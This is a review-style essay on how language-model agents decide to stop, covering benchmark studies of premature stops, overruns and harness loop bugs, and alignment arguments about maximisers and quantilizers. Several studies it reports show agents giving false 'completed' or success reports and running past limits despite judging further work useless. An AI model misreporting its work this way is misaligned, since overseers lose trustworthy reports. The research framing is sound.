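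Under the most common rule, a run ends when the agent sends a message without a tool call, regardless of the message's text. If an agent writes "Next I'll notify the participants" but doesn't call the tool that notifies them, the run ends without notifying them. OpenHands records such a run as finished, although it has a separate status for stuck runs.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a premature stop. Qwen3.7-Max was supposed to carry out a whole research project, including the experiments. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and ended its turn. Pausing there would have been sensible in a chat, but here it ended the project before the model had run any experiments.

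Wang and colleagues compared two stop rules in simulated office and customer-support tasks. When a reply without a tool call ended the agent's turn, 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the model wrote a message instead of acting. When the model instead had to state the task's stage in a marker, it completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks. In 22.7 per cent of these runs, the run ended because the model left out the marker. Only 1.6 per cent ended because the model wrongly marked the task as complete. The marker version also gave the models extra instructions, so the stop rule may not explain the whole difference. Most of the wrong stops recorded in the marker version were failures to send the right signal, so they are little evidence of whether the model believed it had finished.

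### How often agents stop too early or too late

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks in which several agents work together, and used 150 of them to develop a list of 14 types of failure. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that repeated steps were the most common type, at 15.7 per cent of failures, and that failing to recognize that the task was over accounted for 12.4 per cent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same two rates and adds 6.2 per cent for stopping too early. It presents them as results for its own agents, but they match the earlier figures to the decimal, so they probably come from Cemri and Pan's study. If so, agents in that study failed to recognize that a task was over about twice as often as they stopped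 too early.

Repetition is not always a fault. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of its successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones. Labelling failures is also difficult, especially for a machine. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), language models diagnosed failed runs directly, and the best, GPT-5.1, was right only 18 per cent of the time.

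For coding agents, software tests can show when the task was done, so nobody has to label the runs. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after each step an agent took and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. The table shows medians for successful runs on one set of 500 programming tasks.

| Model | First correct version (step) | Steps after it | Share of the run after it (%) |
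|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60 |

The agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading code. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agent later broke its own fix and ended with a wrong version.

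Much of this work was reasonable, because the agents could not see the hidden tests. Even among runs that eventually reached a correct version, 18 to 62 per cent began with a wrong edit, so an agent that always stopped after its first edit would have failed those tasks. Qwen3-Coder solved only 44 per cent of the tasks in the table, so it usually had good reason to doubt its work. Cim and colleagues' figures therefore show what a perfect stopping rule could save, and any real rule would save less.

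### Finishing a task without recognizing it

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an agent completes a task and whether it reports the outcome correctly. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agents saw only camera images, received no message about whether an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report.

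Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both brought the home into the right state in about 40 per cent of tasks. Doubao also gave a correct report in 37.1 per cent of all tasks, but InternVL in only 17.4 per cent. InternVL often overran, using up its steps without reporting anything. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 more often reported a false outcome. Neither problem is inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right state in 57.7 per cent of tasks and also reported it correctly in 56.4 per cent.

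The gap between the two scores can be misleading on its own, because an agent that always claims success shows no gap on tasks where success is the right report. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted false reports. They then told the agents whether each action had worked. This helped models complete more tasks, but it improved reports only for models whose reports already tended to match the state of the home.

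Wang and colleagues tested whether agents know mid-task how far they have got. They used phone and internet support tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. The agents had to end every message with one of four tags: needs information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or completed. The benchmark's records determined which tag was right.

| Model | Correct during the task (%) | Correct after completion (%) |
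|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 48.1 |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often put their messages in a wrapper that the scoring program rejected. The figures for these two ignore the wrapper.)

The older models usually named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was always right during the task, but after completion it often reported that work remained. Except in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, it never reported completion before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. A human support worker might also wait for that confirmation, so part of the apparent error comes from the benchmark's definition of "completed".

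Agents also changed their reports when the state of the task stayed the same. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent still needed and told the agent that another system was responsible for the unfinished step. The share of false "completed" reports rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models. A model might reasonably mean by "completed" that its own part was done, but a program that relied on the tag would end the run with the task unfinished.

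Agents also stop too early on their own. One version of τ²-bench has no customer, and the agent ends the run by calling a "done" function. In this version, GPT-4.1 failed 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 failed 30. In one run, the agent called the function when the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

### Faults in the surrounding program

Some runs fail to end because of an error in the program that runs the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a scanner to search the source code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, or 0.7 per cent of the total, though the scanner may have missed others. They confirmed the faults by reading the code, so they don't know how often these loops run out of control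 in practice.

One of the faults was in a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns neither usable text nor a tool call, the program adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. The program has no limit on attempts, so if the model kept returning empty replies, the program would keep calling it, and each call costs money. A limit of five attempts would stop the loop, even though the empty replies come from the model.

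A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report and a second agent evaluates it and sends it back if it is poor. If the writing agent is limited to 20 rounds per run, the evaluator can still restart it indefinitely.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes bug reports about programs that stopped too late or too early. An AutoGen user complained that the program kept running after one of its agents had terminated. In Flowise, a chain of agents stopped after the first one and never ran the others. Improving the model's judgement would fix neither problem. The record of a run can help to distinguish the model's errors from the program's. If the model sent a valid stop signal and the loop continued, the fault is in the program.

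### When is another step worth its cost?

Even a program without such faults needs a good rule for when to stop. An agent that keeps gathering information may improve its answer, but each step takes time and money. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, express this trade-off as a calculation. If the agent stops at step t and its answer earns a reward r, the run is worth

γᵗ · r,

where γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.95, every step costs 5 per cent of the final reward. The best stopping rule is the one with the highest expected value.

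Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the agent's current chance of being correct. If p′ is its expected chance after one more step, that step is worth taking when

γ · p′ > p.

Suppose an agent is questioning a patient to make a diagnosis, and each question reduces the value of a correct diagnosis by 5 per cent. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being right and the next question is expected to raise this to 60 per cent, it should ask, because 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 is more than 0.50. If a further question would then raise the chance only from 60 to 62 per cent, the agent should stop and give its diagnosis, because 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.589 is less than 0.60. The question would add 2 percentage points, but the reduction would take away 3.1 (5 per cent of 62).

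However, looking only one step ahead can be a mistake, because the expected gain has to include what later steps could add. If that weak question leads to another that raises the chance to 80 per cent, the two together are worth 0.95² × 0.80 = 0.72, and the agent should continue.

An agent doesn't have these probabilities, so Liu, Qu and colleagues trained a small model to recognize when it has enough information. They used simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and had another language model attempt a diagnosis after each answer. They labelled a conversation "stop" at the point where a single question and answer raised this second model's success rate by at least 50 per cent. They then replaced that last exchange with a less useful one, so that the success rate fell below 30 per cent, and labelled the result "continue". Both conversations have the same number of questions,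 so the small model cannot use length to choose the label. Each example also included a written explanation of the decision.

Ordinary training on randomly chosen examples taught the model to stop more often as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on CaRT's pairs, the model became more likely to stop when the diagnosis became possible. It got more diagnoses right than a fixed rule that always asked the model's average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training did not cover, but the original model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than the fixed rule there. CaRT also improved decisions about when to end a chain of mathematical reasoning.

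The contribution of the written explanations is less clear. In a test on 102 conversations, the original model decided correctly 57 per cent of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85 per cent, while training on pairs with explanations raised it to only 66 per cent. Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on the pairs alone had overfitted to this kind of conversation.

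### Budgets and early exits

Software can count rounds, tokens, seconds and dollars exactly, so a budget is the easiest stopping condition to enforce. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several jobs at once, limits the main agent to 100 responses and each of its helper agents to 40. The run ends after 5 million tokens. It also ends when the main agent first calls the finish function, even if results are unread or a required submission is missing.

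A cap limits the size of an overrun but is unrelated to the task. The agent can plan around the cap only if it knows how much is left, and Anthropic's task budgets show it this as a countdown. The context window is also a budget, and overruns use it up. In Cim and colleagues' study, the text in the model's context grew by a median of 30 per cent after the first correct version for Qwen3-Coder and 78 per cent for Laguna-XS.2, on the tasks in the table. Neither study tested whether the models could judge how much of their context window was left.

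An agent can save part of its budget by giving up when it is stuck. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of encouraging this in five simulated environments: telling the agent that it can exit, or having the same language model check after every step whether the run should end. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Average steps |
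|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 76.1 | 19.0 |
| Instruction to exit | 61.2 | 13.8 |
| Check after every step | 70.2 | 13.4 |
| Both must agree | 80.6 | 17.0 |

Some of the losses from early exit were large, although the paper describes them as minor. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama was navigating a grid, the check reduced the average run from 27.1 to 6.6 steps, but it also reduced the success rate from 41.1 to 16.1 per cent. The step counts also leave out the checks themselves, each of which requires another call to the model.

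An agent loop can also stop when its output stops changing, which takes little computation to check. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studied a pair of agents in which one writes an answer and the other criticizes it, normally for six rounds. A small program turned each draft into a vector and measured its distance from the previous one. In one example, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, and the loop stopped after the fourth draft because two distances in a row were below 0.06. On 60 questions, this rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than six full rounds, with almost no change in the quality score. Adding a language model to judge every draft shortened the loop further but more than doubled the token use.

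These savings are weak evidence for the rule, because a fixed cap of three rounds saved 53 per cent at the same quality. Stopping after the first draft saved 86 per cent and scored no worse. Revision didn't improve the answers in this experiment, so almost any early stop would have looked good. Drafts can also stop changing because the agents are stuck on a wrong answer.

### Requiring evidence before the agent may stop

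A stricter remedy is to let the model propose ending the run but not end it itself. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), the agent has to submit a certificate that links every part of its answer to recorded tool results, and a conventional program checks the certificate against a list of what the task requires.

Suppose the task is to find two shops' combined sales in March. In its certificate, the agent claims a total of 550 and cites two database results, 340 and 210. The program checks that both results exist, that both calls succeeded and that the figures are for March and the right shops. It also adds the figures again. If the second figure is for April, the program rejects the certificate, gives the reason and lets the agent continue.

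Jason Liu, the paper's author, first tested several methods on 288 cases in which he had planted a fault. Asking the model to check its own work allowed 252 wrong completions, as many as accepting its statement that it was done. The certificate allowed none, but he had designed most of the faults around what the program checks. In a more demanding experiment, running agents worked on each of 22 tasks three times from a state in which the answer was already supported and three times from one in which evidence was missing.

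| Who approves the stop | Premature stops (of 66) | Supported answers (of 132) | Needless continuations (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing controller with a lenient critic | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| A program that checks the certificate | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The language model prevented more than half of the controller's premature stops, but it also kept many runs going after the task was complete. The certificate avoided both errors, but it used about 4,700 more tokens per run than the controller and cost a quarter of a US cent more. The method works only if somebody has correctly listed what the task requires and the program records tool results accurately. This is practical for a database query but much harder for a request such as "improve this essay", where nobody can say in advance what would count as evidence that the task is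 finished.

### Does poor counting predict poor stopping?

Some agent tasks end at a set number. An agent that has to email 40 customers must track how many emails it has sent, but it can list them in a file and have a program count the entries. In most of the experiments above, a task was finished when a condition was met, such as a software test passing, a lamp being on or a connection being fast enough. An agent can recheck such a condition without a count of the steps it has taken, so a model that miscounts 60 identical letters may still read a test result correctly.

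Dai and Fan found that models' counting capacity correlates with the length of the tasks they can complete, which suggests some connection, but a study of longer tasks points to other causes of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks required more steps, errors in planning and memory became the dominant causes of failure. None of the study's seven failure categories is specifically about stopping, so it cannot show how many runs ended at the wrong point. However, memory errors can cause an agent to stop too early. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting and notify the participants will consider the task complete after moving the meeting if it has forgotten the second half of the request.

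In the CaRT experiments, the model with ordinary training went wrong because it relied on the length of the conversation, and measuring that length more accurately would not have helped. Counting and stopping may both require keeping track of a state despite irrelevant changes. A model's count can depend on the separator between items, and whether it reports a task as finished can depend on who is responsible for the remaining work. To find out whether these errors share a cause, researchers could measure both in the same models and test whether training that reduces one also reduces the other.

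## Could an agent know the limit and still go past it?

Some systems overrun a limit because they have no accurate record of their progress, and others because the record doesn't affect what they do next. An agent could also track its progress accurately, use that information in every decision, and still continue because its objective rewards continuing.

Researchers in AI safety often illustrate this third case with Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. A broom could do this because it can't sense the water level, or because it senses the level but never consults it. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes a broom that senses and consults the level but still floods the room. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew on the institute's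 earlier talk *AI Alignment*, which uses the same example.

### Why a limited goal can lead to endless work

The broom's objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Its program estimates the expected score of each available action and picks the action with the highest expected score it can find. The score cannot exceed 1, but the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so its expected score stays below 1. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares points out that even at a probability of 99.9 per cent, a broom with resources to spare will use them to push the probability higher.

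Suppose success is worth 100 points and the probability that the cauldron is full is 0.99. One more bucket would raise this to 0.995 and costs 0.1 points. Pouring it is worth

(0.995 − 0.99) × 100 − 0.1 = 0.4 points,

so a maximiser pours again. If every bucket halves the remaining doubt, the next three would add 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 points before costs. The broom therefore pours three buckets in all and then stops, because the fourth would cost more than it adds. If water were free, it would never stop.

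### Costs, thresholds and limited optimisation

Raising the penalty for each bucket to 0.6 points would stop the broom immediately. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to planning by including a penalty for further search in the agent's objective.

The standard objection is that the penalty has to account for everything that matters. Suppose each extra bucket does 5 points of damage to the floor, and Mickey left that damage out of the objective. With the original penalty, the broom pours three extra buckets and gains 0.575 points by its own objective, but does 15 points of damage to the floor. The broom might also avoid the penalty, for example by opening a tap if the penalty applies only to buckets.

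A second remedy is a satisfaction threshold. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean seeking an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. A broom that stops once the probability reaches 0.98 would not pour at 0.99. However, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that, in one model of satisficing, exploration never settles if the threshold is too high. If the broom requires 0.9999 but there is always a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden leak, no number of buckets is enough. A threshold also doesn't rule out extreme methods. When the cauldron is empty, flooding the room would also reach 0.98, and the threshold gives the broom no reason to prefer carrying buckets.

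The third remedy limits how hard the system optimises. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed agents called quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary actions, such as those people have taken in the same situation, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose that out of 100 human apprentices with a cauldron at 0.99, 95 stop and 5 pour another bucket. Pouring ranks higher because its expected score is 99.4 points, compared with 99 for stopping. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent picks at random from the ten highest-ranked actions. These are the five pours and five of the stops, so it pours half the time, whereas a maximiser always pours.

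The quantilizer's advantage is greater for rare, extreme actions. If one apprentice in 100,000 floods the room to make sure, and the objective ranks this first, a maximiser always floods the room. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was among the apprentices, so the quantilizer floods the room at most once in 10,000 decisions. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q has an expected harm at most 1/q times that of the apprentices.

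The objection is that this bound only limits risk relative to the actions the quantilizer starts from, and ten times a small risk of catastrophe may be too much. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood per decision gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one flood. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit of optimising.

### Do language models behave like the broom?

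Soares's argument applies to systems that choose actions by their expected score. A language model chooses tokens, and training it with rewards doesn't necessarily make it a maximiser. Training itself can go too far, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a model's score from an automatic judge can keep rising after the real quality of its answers has begun to fall. But this happens during training, and the finished model need not pursue the score. Soares makes a similar point about evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who use birth control. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model acts like a maximiser.

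*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps each. In one, the model chose how much to eat to keep a bodily level near a target, while the level also changed at random. The second had two independent levels. In the third, the model divided up to ten units per step between two resources, each worth less the more of it the model already had. In the last, it harvested potatoes that grew back more slowly if it took too many. After each step, the model received the new state and a reward.

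Both models largely succeeded with one level. With two, they often began well and then drove one level far above its target. When dividing resources, they tended to put everything into one of them. A hint that balance is beneficial helped but did not eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the raw data and selected excerpts but no failure rates, so the study does not show how common these failures are. Both models date from 2024. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover once a runaway had begun.

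The table shows parts of GPT-4o mini's most extreme run with two levels, A and B.

| Step | Amount consumed for A, B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0, 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0, 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0, 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 98 | 0, 320 | 0 | 10,657 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6, 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such runs to runaway optimisers, but the amounts look more like a number sequence that the model keeps extending. In one run, GPT-4o mini mostly asked for 5 more units of B than the last time. In another, with B more than 200 above its target, the amounts for B were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The task rewarded staying near the target, so the model was losing reward. Even a model that only wanted to maximise B could have asked for a million units at once, because the supply was unlimited.

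A general loss of state doesn't explain this well either. At step 99, A was 6 below its target, and at step 100 the model consumed exactly 6 units for A. So the model could still read and correct one level while the other was almost 11,000 too high.

The resource task shows the same kind of sequence. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1. It soon reached 10 and 0 and stayed there until the end. The long stretch at 10 and 0 is consistent with both maximising and repetition, but the gradual shift towards it favours repetition.

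Pihlakas and Kuriakose considered other causes, including training that adds up rewards in a way that makes extreme solutions acceptable. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the explanation that models increasingly continue the pattern of their recent actions. *BioBlue* leaves open why this happens only with several objectives.

### A thermostat with competing instructions

More capable models can hold a single quantity precisely at a target. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026), five models controlled the temperature of a small box with a heater and a fan. Every minute for about six hours, the model received the current temperature and a changing target. Qwen-3 14B was off by 0.086 °C on average, and GPT-4o and Mistral 7B stayed within 1 °C. The two smallest models left the box several degrees too cold, with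 the fan running and the heater low. They seem to have misunderstood the controls, since the smallest sometimes wrote that the fan would warm the box.

The researchers then told the models to use the heater as little as possible. Qwen's average error hardly changed, at 0.098 °C, but Mistral's rose to 6.5 °C because it almost stopped heating. When the instruction applied to the fan instead, Mistral nearly stopped using it and the box overheated. Østensen and colleagues attribute this to a failure to balance the two goals. But the prompt ranked minimal use above temperature, so Mistral arguably followed its instructions, and tracking the temperature better would not have corrected its behavior.

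### Judging a search useless and searching again

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can recognise a reason to stop without acting on it. The agents answered questions with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text, and had at most eight actions per question. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that asking would not influence the model's next action.

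When the tool was failing, the models called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer at most 7 per cent of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

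One useless result is weak evidence that a tool has failed, so an agent should become more likely to stop as such results accumulate. To separate this from simply stopping late, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one useful).

Δ is positive when an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero when it stops at a fixed step. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. Showing three of them their running count of useless results did not help; they scored between −0.24 and −0.14. Writing the rule "answer after five useless results" into the prompt gave two of the four models slightly positive scores. Δ reached 0.33 to 0.37 only when the surrounding program enforced the rule by removing every option except answering. Enforcing the rule also raised Claude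 Haiku 4.5's overall success from 50 to 60 per cent.

The researchers also asked these agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. The agents did not always choose the option they rated more likely to succeed. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. For the three smallest models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time.

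The basic prompt left out the action limit and the rule that a missing answer counted as wrong, so some of the searching may have been reasonable. But when the prompt included both, the small models still mostly waited until the last action. When the limit was doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth and gave no more correct answers. Deducting 0.05 points per search, with 1 point for a correct answer, did not make them stop earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the deduction, but it then answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

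Habit also seems to influence how long coding agents work. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), where agents wrote programs to play games, how long an agent worked depended mainly on the model and little on the game, for all but one of the models. A maximiser should instead work longer on games where more work improves the result.

### Would better tracking be enough?

One could expect most overruns to disappear as models get better at tracking state. The results with a single level and with the thermostat support this, and better tracking can even help a maximiser. If a more accurate gauge raised the broom's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, another bucket that halved the remaining uncertainty would add only 0.05 points. With a penalty of 0.1 points per bucket, the broom would stop.

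But this depends on the objective. If the objective doesn't penalize using water, any remaining doubt that the cauldron is full is a reason to keep pouring. If the broom earns a point per bucket, it will continue even when it is certain that the cauldron is full. Soares also points out that a system with false beliefs tends to score worse on its own objective, so it has an incentive to correct them. It has no similar incentive to correct a wrong objective, because it scores well by pursuing it.

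*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that optimisers treat even absolute limits as weights to trade against other goals. If crossing a limit loses 10 points but gains 11, an optimiser crosses it. This applies to limits inside the objective. If a program instead removes the option to search again, as in the experiment with failing tools, no reward can outweigh that limit, unless the agent finds another way to continue.

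Better tracking is therefore unlikely to be enough. In the clearest failures, the models had the relevant state available and didn't act on it. The argument about objectives is sound for systems that maximise, but these experiments provide little evidence that current language models overrun for that reason. The closest case is Mistral's thermostat, where the problematic priority came from the prompt.

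Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one part of a task at a time:

| Change to the task | If the model loses track | If it repeats a pattern | If it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the exact state and limit | Fewer overruns | Little change | Fewer overruns only if doubt made continuing worthwhile |
| Hide its earlier actions | Little change | Fewer overruns | Little change |
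| Charge more for each action | Little change | Little change | Earlier stops |

*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes several tests of this kind. One shows the model only the latest state, which is enough to choose the best action in the *BioBlue* tasks. Another inserts a runaway into the record of a run that had been going well. If the model continues the inserted runaway but behaves normally without a history, repetition is the likely cause. Pihlakas notes that a model might also infer from an extreme level that a runaway is under way and add to it.

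To test whether objectives influence overrunning, researchers could train copies of one model with different rewards for continuing and check that all the copies track the state and the limit equally well. They could then give the copies new tasks with the same instructions. If the copies rewarded more for continuing overran more often, the difference would have to come from the training rewards.
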